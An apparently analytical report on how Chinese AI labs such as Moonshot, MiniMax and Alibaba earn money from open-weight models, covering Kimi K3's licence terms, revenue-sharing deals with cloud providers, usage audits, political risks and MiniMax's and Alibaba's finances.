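Moonshot launched K3 on July 16, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). For the next eleven days, customers could use it only through Moonshot's own apps and API. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) calls expensive by Chinese standards. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cost less than a third as much for output, while Anthropic's Fable cost $50 per million output tokens. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) also says that Moonshot didn't sell K3 as a cheap substitute for American models. K3's test scores partly justified its price. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work done by agents, only Fable 5 scored higher.

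Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026) reports that Moonshot stopped selling new consumer subscriptions on July 19, after requests over the previous 48 hours nearly filled its computing clusters, and that it planned to reopen them gradually as it added capacity. Until then, Moonshot reserved its computing power for existing subscribers, according to TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch* (2026). Moonshot couldn't take full advantage of being the only seller because it had to turn away people who wanted to pay.

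Moonshot released the Kimi K3 weights on July 27. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, Willison (2026) found seven providers offering the model on OpenRouter that day, most at Moonshot's own price.

Moonshot followed the same order with its next model, K3.1 Pro, which it put on sale on October 23. It published the weights about twelve days later, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). A delay like this makes the lab the only seller when developers are most eager to try the model.

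### Why most customers need a host

K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes. K3 uses only a small part of its parameters for each token (about 104 billion of 2.8 trillion in K3.1 Pro, which is the same size), but that part changes from one token to the next, so the whole model has to sit in fast memory. A company using graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each would need 49 of them just to hold the weights.

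Dell's model portal has a copy of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page that lists one compatible Dell server, which uses Nvidia's B300 chips. Such a machine usually has eight of these chips, with about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total. An Amazon guide to running K3 on rented machines, reproduced in HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS*, warns that models of this size need purpose-built infrastructure and specialized software as well as high-end chips.

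A company that does rent such a server pays for it around the clock. At $40 an hour, for example, that would be about $29,000 a month. An agent that reads 1 billion tokens and writes 100 million in a month would cost $4,500 at K3's launch price, and less with a discount for repeated input. Renting would save money only if the company had more than six times that much work, and it would still have to hire people to keep the server running. A host, by contrast, can fill the same machine with requests from hundreds of customers.

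Analysts cited in Reuters' *China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* (2026) expect few customers to run K3 themselves. This matters to Moonshot because its license lets companies of any size use K3 internally for free. Many would probably run K3 themselves if it were smaller, as Coinbase already does with GLM-5.2, which is about a quarter of K3's size.

### The license

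Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed, and Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* says it attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later models. The modified MIT license for Kimi K2, from July 2025, required the largest commercial users only to display the model's name (ScanCode LicenseDB, *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*). Moonshot kept the modified MIT license at least until Kimi K2.6, which NVIDIA (2026) added to its model catalog in April.

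The K3 license, which Moonshot AI published with the weights, has four operative clauses. The first is routine and requires users to keep the copyright notice and obey the law.

The second clause is the one meant to bring in money. Like Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 license, it applies to any company that runs a "Model as a Service" business, which means giving others access to a model and meaningful control over it. It doesn't cover finished products with a model built into particular features, or services that only relay requests to someone else's servers. OpenRouter therefore needs no agreement, but the hosts behind it may.

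A company in this business needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have taken in more than $20 million over any twelve consecutive months. All of their revenue counts, including revenue unrelated to Kimi. The K2 license also had a $20 million threshold, but it applied to monthly revenue, and companies that exceeded it only had to display the model's name. Z.ai set its threshold for GLM-5.3 at $10 billion a year, 500 times the K3 threshold.

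The company needs the agreement before it uses K3 "for any commercial purpose", which covers more than hosting. Amazon runs a model service and is far above the threshold, so it would need Moonshot's consent even to put K3 in a shopping assistant. A retailer that doesn't sell access to models could build the same assistant without Moonshot's consent.

The third clause keeps the K2 rule about names, so the largest commercial products must prominently display "Kimi K3".

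The fourth clause exempts two kinds of use from both the agreement and the display rule. The first is internal use, as long as nobody outside the company gets the model or its output. The second is use through Moonshot's own products or through "certified inference partners". The second exemption gives hosts a reason to become certified, since a large customer that buys from a certified host doesn't have to put Kimi's name on its product.

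The license requires the host to negotiate with Moonshot but doesn't set a percentage, fee or revenue share, so Moonshot can ask each host for different terms.

Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" and says that nearly every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. One user on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page exaggerates in arguing that no company small enough to be exempt could run K3, since the hardware costs about $1 million. A startup with one or two servers could stay under $20 million in revenue for some time, but it would know before buying them that it would have to sign an agreement once it passed that threshold.

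### The talks with the clouds

Amazon was already selling access to Kimi K2.5 when K3 came out, having added it to Bedrock in February (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models*, 2026). Interconnected notes that the requirement to make a deal was new with K3, so the K2.5 license didn't require Amazon to pay anything.

Moonshot also rents cloud infrastructure from Amazon and sells its own API through Amazon's online software marketplace, its head of enterprise sales, Huang Zhenxin, said in an interview two weeks before K3's launch (智东西, *对话Kimi B端负责人黄震昕*, 2026). Chips were so scarce that Moonshot limited how many tokens a minute each sales channel could use, though it gave the marketplace priority. Bedrock doesn't have this problem because it runs the model on Amazon's machines. According to IT168's *月之暗面Kimi借助亚马逊云科技推进全球业务发展* (2026), Bedrock's filters for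 harmful content and malicious prompts also apply to Kimi models, which may reassure companies that wouldn't buy from Moonshot directly.

On August 26, Reuters reported that Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, citing three people familiar with the talks. Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the revenue from K3-related services on their clouds, in line with the terms it had outlined to other major customers. The talks were at an early stage. One of the sources said the two sides hadn't settled how to divide the revenue, who could access data, or how to audit token usage.

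Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud platforms, according to Reuters' sources, who gave no details. The Chinese IT services company Chinasoft International said in July that it had a revenue-sharing agreement with Moonshot but did not disclose the split.

Amazon added K3 to Bedrock in September. 吕 (2026) reported in *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* on September 21 that the revenue-sharing arrangement had taken effect, with payments based on how much customers use the model. Moonshot had a similar arrangement with Alibaba's cloud and was pursuing others with several foreign clouds. TMTPost's *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* describes the Amazon deal as the first of its kind between a Chinese model company and one of the three big global clouds. Neither report gives the percentage. Moonshot asked for "up to 30%" early in the talks, so Amazon may well be paying less.

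Z.ai's models reached Bedrock the same way two weeks later. As with GLM-5.3, the stricter license probably helped, but so did a much stronger model.

### What Moonshot keeps from each dollar

Moonshot's gross margin determines whether it earns more from a revenue share or a direct sale. With a margin of 25%, Moonshot keeps 25 cents of each dollar that customers spend on its own API. If they spend that dollar through Amazon instead, Amazon pays for the computing, and a 30% share gives Moonshot 30 cents. With a margin of 75%, Moonshot would earn 45 cents less on each dollar that moved to Amazon.

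Moonshot's real margin could be anywhere from 20% to about 83%. UBS estimated margins of 20% to 40% for Chinese model companies' APIs, while DeepSeek earns about 83%.

A low margin makes the 30% share attractive to Moonshot but hard for a host to pay. Suppose K3 costs 75 cents to serve for every dollar of sales. Moonshot would make 25 cents on a dollar of direct sales and 30 cents on a dollar of a host's sales, but a host with the same costs and prices as Moonshot would lose 5 cents. For the host to profit while Moonshot earns more than it would from a direct sale, the host has to run the model more cheaply than Moonshot or charge more for it. The American clouds may manage this, since they can buy Nvidia's best chips freely and Moonshot can't. A small host that rents its chips probably couldn't.

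The share also makes it harder for hosts to undercut Moonshot. A host with serving costs of 60 cents could sell K3 for 70 cents if it owed Moonshot nothing, but with a 30% share it would need to charge almost 86 cents just to break even. This may be why most hosts on OpenRouter matched Moonshot's price on the first day. One of the Hugging Face commenters argues that hosts that need Moonshot's permission won't compete much on price. But the first day is early to judge, since it took three weeks for eight of the 26 other hosts of GLM-5.3 Flash to charge less than Z.ai.

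Some cloud customers would never have bought directly from Moonshot, because they distrust a Chinese company with their data or buy everything through one cloud provider. The examples so far have left these customers out by assuming that every cloud sale replaces a direct sale. Moonshot gains from a deal if its share of all the cloud's Kimi K3 sales is worth more than the profit on the direct sales it loses. The table shows how many dollars of cloud sales Moonshot would need to make up for each $1 of direct sales lost.

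| Moonshot's share of cloud sales | Direct margin of 25% | Direct margin of 50% | Direct margin of 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $0.83 | $1.67 | $2.50 |
| 20% | $1.25 | $2.50 | $3.75 |
| 10% | $2.50 | $5.00 | $7.50 |

GLM-5.3 Flash allows a rough estimate. In its first three weeks, other hosts gained about 1.27 tokens for every token Z.ai lost. If the same ratio held for spending on K3, each dollar Moonshot lost would come with $1.27 of cloud sales. A 30% share of those sales would give Moonshot 38 cents, so it would gain only if its margin on the lost sales were below 38%. With a 10% share, it would receive 13 cents and almost certainly lose money.

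The big clouds probably bring in more new customers than Flash's hosts did. Reuters calls the clouds the main way model providers reach large companies. Flash's hosts on OpenRouter mostly competed for developers who could already buy from Z.ai.

The calculation is much simpler when Moonshot is short of chips. In July it was turning customers away, so a sale on Amazon would not have taken revenue from its own service, and even a 5% share would have been a gain. The Information's *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model* reports that Moonshot also doesn't have enough advanced Nvidia chips to train Kimi K4, which it plans to make significantly larger than K3. Any request that Amazon serves leaves Moonshot a little more computing power for other work.

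The license does not protect Moonshot from competing models. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a third less than K3. That is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but more than DeepSeek charges. If K3.1 Pro costs as much to run as K3, a 50% margin on K3 becomes 25% on K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's 30% share of the price of a million output tokens would also fall, from $4.50 to $3.00, and a host with the same costs as Moonshot could no longer afford to pay it.

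Moonshot now sells a fast version of K3.1 Pro, which gives customers a reason not to leave for a faster host. It costs twice the normal price, and Moonshot says it runs two to three times as fast. In tests cited by *The Reaction of Financial Markets*, K3 produced about 33 tokens per second, so a 10,000-token answer took about five minutes.

Even generous revenue shares would do little to close the gap with the American labs. Chinese companies would need another $10.7 billion a year to halve it. To earn that from a 30% share, they would need foreign clouds to sell almost $36 billion of their models a year, more than half of Anthropic's annualized revenue in July. Much smaller sums would matter to Moonshot, which has an ARR of about $1 billion. If foreign clouds sold $1 billion of K3 a year, a 30% share would bring Moonshot $300 million with almost no direct costs.

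### Who checks the usage

Once a host has copied the weights, Moonshot can't see how the host uses them. The public license gives Moonshot no right to inspect anyone's records, so any such right has to be in the separate agreement. This helps explain why token audits came up in the talks with cloud providers.

An audit also has to count repeated input tokens separately, because repeated input to K3.1 Pro costs $0.20 per million tokens, a tenth of the price of new input. An agent that sends 1 billion input tokens is billed $560 if 80% of them are repeats and $2,000 if none are. A host that reported the right total but too many repeats could cut its payment to Moonshot by more than two-thirds. Moonshot and the host also have to agree on what counts as revenue when the host gives a customer free credits or includes K3 in a larger contract at a discount.

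Moonshot could check much of this from the bills the cloud sends its customers, without seeing what the customers typed. If Moonshot also wanted prompts and answers, perhaps to improve its models, a cloud that promises to keep customers' data private would have good reason to refuse. Reuters doesn't say which kind of data the two sides disagreed about.

Moonshot can easily spot a host that offers K3 without signing an agreement if the host advertises the model on a public platform such as OpenRouter. It would have much more trouble finding one that offers K3 under another name or only in private contracts.

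The license also covers "derivative works", so a host above the threshold still needs an agreement if it fine-tunes K3 and sells access to the result. But enforcing this depends on someone recognizing the model, and in the case of Cursor's Composer 2, an outside developer did. A product like Cursor might not need an agreement. If the company doesn't also sell access to models, it can argue that K3 is part of its coding tool. If that argument holds, it only has to display the model's name.

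The license is even less clear about models trained on K3's answers. It doesn't say whether such a model would be a derivative work if it contains none of K3's weights. Fortune reports that the American startup Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early training data for its Inkling model. If a company did the same with K3, Moonshot would have a hard time proving where the data came from.

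Moonshot probably doesn't have to rely on lawsuits with the biggest hosts. Amazon would risk its reputation if it hid usage from a supplier, and it will want the next Kimi model on release day. A small host in a country where Moonshot is unlikely to sue risks less by hiding usage, but it also has less revenue to share.

### Political risks

On July 21, within a week of K3's launch, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was considering sanctioning Moonshot and adding it to a trade blacklist. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused the company of developing K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable, or training K3 on Fable's answers. He also said Moonshot had obtained servers with restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports both officials'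 statements.

According to Reuters, Moonshot told China's National Business Daily that K3's performance came from original changes to its architecture, and rejected suggestions that distillation explained it. K3 does have a new architecture, which Moonshot describes on the model's page. But a lab can still train a new architecture on another model's answers, so this doesn't rule out distillation. Kratsios said only that the government had information about the distillation, so neither side's account is easy to check.

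The license makes it easier for the US government to stop Moonshot's American business. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official and export controls expert, who thinks it is unclear whether courts would let the government ban the use of Chinese weights when no contract is involved, since downloading them might count as receiving information. A contract to pay Moonshot is much easier to restrict. If the Treasury put Moonshot on a sanctions list, American companies could no longer do business with it. The Commerce Department can also block technology transactions with companies from countries it considers adversaries, although it has rarely used this power.

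Sanctions would therefore hurt Moonshot more under the K3 license than under the K2 license. Amazon would presumably have to drop K3 and stop paying Moonshot, while Chinese hosts could continue as before. Companies that run K3 on their own servers might also be able to continue, but they pay Moonshot nothing. Amazon went ahead with K3 two months after Bessent's threat, so it evidently thought the risk was worth taking.

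The House chairmen's proposal to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work could reduce sales without banning K3. If the rule covered only the contracts, Amazon could still sell K3 to everyone else. If it also required companies to prove that they used no Chinese model in their government work, some contractors might avoid K3 altogether to save paperwork.

China may add restrictions of its own. In October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, which could include running a Chinese model in an American data center. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases, so K3 on Bedrock would probably be allowed. It also doesn't cover API access, so Moonshot could keep selling to foreigners from its own servers. But Moonshot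 might need Beijing's permission to give Amazon a new model before publishing the weights, or a version it never publishes.

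## MiniMax: restricted licenses and the cost of the next model

A few months before Moonshot published the K3 license, MiniMax tried a stricter one for M2.7, a language model it released in spring 2026. The license banned all commercial use without MiniMax's written approval. Developers complained, and MiniMax eased the terms for its next model. MiniMax has to publish accounts because its shares trade in Hong Kong, and they show that it nearly quadrupled its revenue in a year but still depends on investors.

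### The M2.7 license

In February, MiniMax (2026) released an earlier model, M2.5, under a license that let anyone use, change and redistribute it for free. The license prohibited some uses, such as military ones, but generally allowed commercial use. Amazon could therefore start selling access to M2.5 in March without owing MiniMax anything.

The MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026, which came with M2.7, defines commercial use as any use "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation". That covers selling access to the model, building it into a paid product, and deploying a fine-tuned version for business. The Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 licenses exempt smaller hosts, but this one has no revenue threshold, so a one-person startup needed permission for commercial use just as Amazon did. Companies with permission also had to display "Built with MiniMax M2.7". Personal use was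 free, as was noncommercial work by nonprofits and academic researchers.

MiniMax seems to have decided on the ban late. One developer noticed that the model's files included milder terms six hours before the release. In an earlier license file, MiniMax (2025) asked commercial users only to display the model's name.

Ryan Lee of MiniMax explained the change in a discussion on M2.7's Hugging Face page, saying the company was trying to balance open-source values with "business sustainability". Lee said some colleagues had opposed publishing the weights at all, and the license was the best outcome Lee could get.

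Lee also blamed careless hosts. A host can save memory by storing the weights at lower precision, which can make the answers worse. Lee wrote that some hosts had done this too aggressively, while others had used the wrong settings or quietly substituted a different model. Users who got poor answers then blamed MiniMax.

Some developers replied that MiniMax should protect its trademark instead, by letting anyone host the model but reserving the MiniMax name for hosts that met a quality standard. This is a good objection, because the license also restricted companies that ran M2.7 only for their own use and so couldn't mislead anyone else's customers. Bad hosting explains why MiniMax wanted control over hosts, but its need for income better explains why it restricted every other business.

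Other developers couldn't tell what the license allowed. One asked whether they needed permission to write a commercial application with M2.7's help. Another imagined using the model at the weekend to fix a bug in Linux, which cloud companies would later run on their servers. Lee answered that personal use was free and that companies wouldn't necessarily have to pay, but commenters pointed out that the text of the license mattered more than an employee's reading of it. Doubts like these can drive users away even if the lab never enforces the license. One developer who liked the model said they might have to look for another "just to be sure".

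### Easier terms for M3

MiniMax put M3 on sale around June 1 and promised to publish the weights within about ten days, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax M3 debuts eclipsing GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro*. The M3 license requires written authorization only if the products that use the model bring in more than $20 million a year. Below that, a business only has to notify MiniMax once by email and display "Built with MiniMax M3".

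The $20 million limit in M3's license refers to the revenue of the products and services that use M3. PulseAugur's *MiniMax AI releases open-weight multimodal M3 model*, which summarizes an announcement by the host Fireworks, instead describes it as a limit on the company's revenue. Read literally, the license would let Amazon put M3 in a small new product after sending one email, whereas the K3 license counts all of a company's revenue. It is less clear how the M3 limit applies to a cloud platform that sells many models, since the "product" could be the whole platform or only the access to M3 that it sells.

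Developers thanked MiniMax for the new terms, though one still found the definition of commercial use ambiguous. Another asked MiniMax to apply the M3 license to M2.7 so they could use the older model professionally.

### What the licenses have earned

There is little sign that the language-model licenses have brought in much money. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) divides revenue into consumer products and business services, with no separate figure for licenses. It attributes the growth in business revenue to more paying users, more API calls and the Token Plan, a subscription. Business revenue could include some license fees, but MiniMax would probably have mentioned them if they were large.

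The best evidence of paid licenses is for MiniMax's video, audio and music models. Comfy, which makes software for generating images and video, describes itself in *MiniMax commercial licensing* (2026) as the only official reseller of these licenses. Comfy offers a monthly license for up to ten users and an annual one for companies that build the models into their products. Neither license allows the buyer to host a model and sell access to it.

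These licenses may matter most for H3, the video model whose weights MiniMax published in the summer. According to the hosting company Atlas Cloud, H3's free license excludes the United States, the European Union, Britain and South Korea. A studio in Los Angeles would therefore need either a paid license to run H3 on its own machines or a hosted service. Comfy doesn't publish its prices, but even if 10,000 studios each paid $100 a month, the total before Comfy's share would be $12 million a year, or 1.5% of MiniMax's August ARR.

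MiniMax published the weights of its newest language model, M3.1 Flash, on October 23, and Together AI, Fireworks, Nebius, Baseten, Modal and DigitalOcean supported it the same day, according to 凤凰网's *MiniMax开源M3.1 Flash* (2026). These partnerships show that the model is widely distributed. They may also include revenue shares like those of Moonshot and Z.ai, but the article doesn't mention any payment, so they aren't yet evidence of income.

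### Accounts for the first half of 2026

MiniMax's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $116.6 million, up 283% from a year earlier. The table's middle column comes from subtracting the first-half 2025 figures from the full-year figures in MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and asiabits' *$79 million in revenue, 236 million users, but $1.87 billion in losses*.

| MiniMax, $ million | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
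|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer products | 21.2 | about 32 | 42.6 |
| API and other business services | 9.2 | about 17 | 73.9 |
| **Revenue** | **30.4** | **48.6** | **116.6** |
| Gross profit | 3.7 | 16.4 | 20.8 |
| Gross margin | 12.1% | 33.7% | 17.9% |
| Research and development | 124.3 | about 126 | 296.9 |
| Adjusted net loss | 138.7 | 112.1 | 293.0 |

The consumer products, which include the video generator Hailuo and the companion app Talkie, brought in 70% of revenue in the first half of 2025 but only 37% a year later, even though their sales doubled. Revenue from mainland China grew more than fivefold, compared with a little over threefold elsewhere, so at least some Chinese customers are increasingly willing to pay.

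MiniMax's gross margin fell by nearly half between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, to 17.9%, as revenue rose 140% and gross profit only 27%. MiniMax compares the 17.9% with an earlier margin of 12.1% and credits more efficient infrastructure for the improvement.

The API business probably caused most of this drop. Its gross margin was 69.4% in the first nine months of 2025, according to China Innovation Watch, compared with 23.3% for the whole company, which implies a margin of only about 4% or 5% on consumer products. If the API margin had stayed at 69.4%, the API business would have made a gross profit of $51 million in the first half of 2026, and consumer products would have had to make a gross loss of $30 million on sales of $43 million. More likely, consumer margins stayed about the same and the API margin fell to around 26%, close to Z.ai's. The launch discount on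 M3 may have contributed, and so may MiniMax's subscriptions, which start at $20 a month regardless of how much a heavy user costs to serve.

The adjusted net loss more than doubled. It excludes stock paid to employees, listing costs and changes in the accounting value of certain shares and bonds. With these included, the loss fell from $402 million to $358 million.

### How $117 million becomes $800 million

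Doubling the half-year revenue gives an annual rate of $233 million. Yet MiniMax told investors in August that its ARR had passed $800 million, according to 财经网's *MiniMax 8 月 ARR 超 8 亿美元，B 端收入占比已升至 80%* (2026). Both figures can be right if sales grew fast enough over the summer.

MiniMax also said that second-quarter revenue was 81.8% higher than first-quarter revenue, which makes it possible to calculate both.

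| Period in 2026 | Revenue, $ million | Average month, $ million | Annual rate, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 41 | 14 | 165 |
| April–June | 75 | 25 | 301 |
| August (implied by ARR) | 67 | 67 | 800 |

The first row matches asiabits' report of more than $150 million in ARR in February. Monthly revenue grew by about 22% a month between the first and second quarters, then had to grow by nearly 40% a month to reach $67 million by August. That is fast but possible, since M3 came out in June and H3 followed in the summer. For comparison, Z.ai's ARR rose 60% in one month.

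The filing doesn't mention ARR, so it's unclear how MiniMax calculates the figure. It could be based on an unusually good few weeks, or on payments for subscriptions that MiniMax can't yet count as revenue. At the end of June, MiniMax had received only $18 million for services it hadn't yet delivered, but these prepayments could have grown since.

Token counts don't show how much MiniMax earns. The company says M3.1 Flash handled more than 100 trillion tokens in its first 72 hours. At M3's launch price of $0.30 per million input tokens, those tokens would have brought in $30 million in three days, or about $3.7 billion a year. Unless revenue had more than quadrupled since August, many of the tokens must have been free, discounted or repeated input.

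The next accounts will be a better test. If sales stay at the August level through December, MiniMax will take in $333 million in those five months, almost three times its revenue for the first half. Its 2026 revenue would then be around $500 million, far below the $800 million ARR even if that figure is accurate.

### Why gross profit doesn't pay for the next model

MiniMax earned 7 cents in gross profit for every dollar it spent on research and development in the first half of 2026. The company says its research spending rose mainly because of cloud bills for training. Sales have grown since June, but at the August sales rate and the first-half margin, gross profit would still be only $143 million a year, about a quarter of what MiniMax was spending on research.

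MiniMax has little time to earn this money from each model. It released three generations, M2 to M2.5, in 108 days, and M3.1 Flash replaced M3 as its newest language model in less than five months. In five months at the August sales rate, MiniMax would earn about $60 million in gross profit while spending $247 million on research. Even if its overall margin were 69.4%, its gross profit would be $231 million, still slightly less than the research cost.

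MiniMax can't easily stop training new models either, because customers will switch to a rival's better model. Each new model also tends to cost more to train. MiniMax plans to give M3 Pro about 3 trillion parameters, seven times as many as M3.

Serving more customers also takes more servers, often before those customers have paid. In the first half of 2026, MiniMax's property and equipment rose from $1.6 million to $75 million, and its prepayments to suppliers and similar assets rose from $17 million to $266 million. The filing doesn't explain these increases, but computing is the most likely reason. Huxiu argues that a successful model can leave its lab shorter of money, because the lab has to pay for more inference and the next round of training at the same time.

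Closed labs have the same problem. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have suggested that each model earns back its own development cost, and that their companies lose money only because the next model costs more. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) tested this for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model from August to December 2025. They estimated that OpenAI earned $6 billion from all its products in those four months and spent $4 billion on inference, leaving a gross profit of about $2 billion. In the four months before GPT-5's release, OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development.

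GPT-5's gross profit therefore covered about 40% of that spending. MiniMax's gross profit in the first half of 2026 covered about 17% of its research spending in the second half of 2025. The comparison is rough because research for one model also helps with later ones, and some of OpenAI's $5 billion may have had little to do with GPT-5. Sevilla and colleagues also count all of OpenAI's revenue, including sales of older models, which makes GPT-5 look more profitable than it was.

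So keeping the weights private doesn't by itself solve the problem. OpenAI could charge everyone who used GPT-5, yet it still didn't recover four months of research spending while GPT-5 was the leading model. But its annualized revenue has since roughly doubled, to $40 billion, which gives it more money for training.

MiniMax covers the difference with investors' money. In July it raised HK$16 billion (about $2 billion) from new shares and convertible bonds, which brought its cash to more than $3 billion, according to 信報財經新聞's *稀宇科技:未來ARR增長續由模型能力提升推動*. That would last about five years at the first-half rate of losses, but less if MiniMax keeps buying equipment and training larger models. The bonds come due in 2027, and holders can exchange them for shares at HK$335 each. If the shares are trading below that price, MiniMax will probably have to repay about $830 million in cash, slightly more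 than its August ARR.

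## Alibaba and ByteDance: owning the cloud or keeping the model closed

MiniMax needs investors' money to pay for its next model, while Alibaba and ByteDance can use profits from their other businesses. Alibaba has published hundreds of Qwen models, while ByteDance has kept its models largely proprietary, as Fortune (2026) notes. Open weights do not seem to be the whole reason Chinese labs earn so little, because ByteDance also earns far less than OpenAI. Its ARR of about $4 billion is the highest of any Chinese AI developer but only a tenth of OpenAI's.

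### How Alibaba profits from a free model

In November 2025, an interviewer at the University of Hong Kong asked Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, how the company made money while being so generous with its models. "We don't make money from AI, that's the answer," Tsai replied, referring to the models themselves. He compared Alibaba's customers to hotel guests, who could build a place to stay but would rather rent a room and pay for extras.

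Suppose a company builds a customer-service assistant on Qwen and spends $100 a month on servers, storage and networking. Alibaba receives the $100 if the company rents them from Alibaba, but nothing if it runs Qwen on Amazon's machines. Alibaba would also receive the $100 if the company ran DeepSeek on Alibaba's machines instead. Giving Qwen away therefore pays off only if it attracts customers who would otherwise have rented elsewhere or not at all, and nobody outside Alibaba can easily count them.

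Alibaba's cloud business is growing fast. The April–June figures below come from its quarterly results (Alibaba, 2026). The July–September figures come from *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (程, 2026) and *阿里最新财报* (Yicai, 2026).

| Alibaba, billion yuan | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue | 48.4 | 61.0 |
| AI-related products | 12.4 | 17.9 |
| Adjusted cloud profit margin | 12% | 14.5% |
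| Capital spending, whole company | 67.7 | 50.5 |
| Free cash flow, whole company | −44.7 | −34.5 |

Access to models probably makes up a small part of Alibaba's cloud revenue. AI-related products brought in $10.7 billion at an annual rate in the third quarter, and Rhodium Group put Alibaba's ARR at $2.4 billion in August. Even if all of that ARR came from model access, it would be 22% of AI-related revenue and less than 7% of cloud revenue. The rest presumably comes from renting out machines and the software that manages them.

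The $2.4 billion leaves out more than three-quarters of Alibaba's AI-related revenue. If that figure includes some cloud computing, as EconoTimes reported, model access is an even smaller share. Counting all of Alibaba's AI-related revenue would reduce the ratio of American to Chinese revenue from 9.8 to 5.5. But that comparison would be unfair unless the American total also included what Amazon, Microsoft and Google earn from renting out machines for AI.

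In March, Alibaba's managers predicted that model access would become its cloud unit's largest product, according to The National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth*. Token use on Model Studio, Alibaba's platform for selling access to models, had risen sixfold in three months.

For now, cloud profits don't cover what Alibaba spends on AI. The division that develops its models and AI apps had an adjusted loss of 13.9 billion yuan in the second quarter, while the cloud division had an adjusted profit of 5.6 billion. At the same margin, the cloud division would need quarterly revenue of about 119 billion yuan to cover that loss, roughly two and a half times what it had. Some of the loss must come from the Qwen app and other products rather than from training models. Alibaba can afford the loss because its e-commerce division earned almost 40 billion yuan in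 the same quarter.

### Alibaba as a host of other labs' models

Model Studio also sells access to GLM, MiniMax and DeepSeek models, charging for input and output tokens, according to The Bamboo Works. Alibaba is therefore a third-party host for the startups' models, as Amazon is. When a customer chooses GLM over Qwen on Model Studio, Alibaba loses a Qwen user but still collects the token fees. The startups lose out whichever model the customer chooses, unless they have a revenue-sharing deal, as Moonshot does with Alibaba's cloud.

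Alibaba can also earn money from the startups before they have a model to sell. Rhodium Group calls the AI labs major consumers of the big cloud companies' computing power. A lab that trains a model on rented machines pays the cloud company whether or not the model succeeds. If several labs release good models and prices collapse, the cloud company may benefit, because cheaper models attract more users who need computing power.

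This works best where customers want to use Alibaba's cloud. Alibaba had 38.1% of China's AI cloud market in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia that Alibaba cites in its results. An American company that adopts Qwen is much more likely to run it on its own machines or an American cloud. Alibaba earns nothing from Airbnb's use of Qwen, for example.

Qwen's download counts don't show how many downloads led to a sale. Qwen had nearly 1 billion cumulative downloads by early 2026. By August, Alibaba was reporting more than 3 billion downloads of over 460 models, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. Such a large increase in a few months may partly reflect a different way of counting.

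### Which Qwen models stay closed

Alibaba had never released the weights of all its models. 华尔街见闻's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同* describes two lines of models going back to at least 2024, one open-weight and the other of larger, closed "Max" models. The trillion-parameter model Alibaba released in September 2025 was also closed.

In spring 2026, Alibaba began withholding the weights of kinds of models it had previously released openly. It launched three closed models in one week, including Qwen3.6-Plus, which specializes in coding, and Qwen3.5-Omni, which handles text, images, sound and video. The previous Omni model had been open-weight. Hwang, writing for the Korean outlet DigitalToday, reports Alibaba's explanation that developers downloaded the Omni models less than others. Low downloads would explain why few people would miss the weights, but they don't explain why Alibaba withheld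 them. Hwang describes the closed releases as an effort to make money.

In August Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first Max model anyone could download. The free version handles only text and accepts up to 262,000 tokens by default, while the version on Alibaba's cloud also reads images, accepts a million tokens and includes built-in tools. Developers can test and adapt the free model, but a company that wants the complete product has to buy it from Alibaba.

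The license for Qwen3.8-Max resembles Moonshot's for Kimi K3. A company that sells access to models needs Alibaba's permission if its group revenue exceeds $50 million over any twelve consecutive months. The same rule applies to companies that offer an "AI work assistant", a category the K3 license doesn't single out. Alibaba sells such an assistant, QwenWork, so the rule also gives it some control over competitors that want to build one with Qwen3.8-Max. Forkast reports that Alibaba was negotiating revenue shares with companies that use the model but had not settled on a rate. Alibaba also released a much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, under the permissive Apache 2.0 license.

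Three months later, on November 16, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max with closed weights. Only one earlier Max model, Qwen3.8-Max, had been open, although *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the new model with "earlier Qwen flagships". Alibaba plans to publish small and medium-sized Qwen4 models later, according to TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*.
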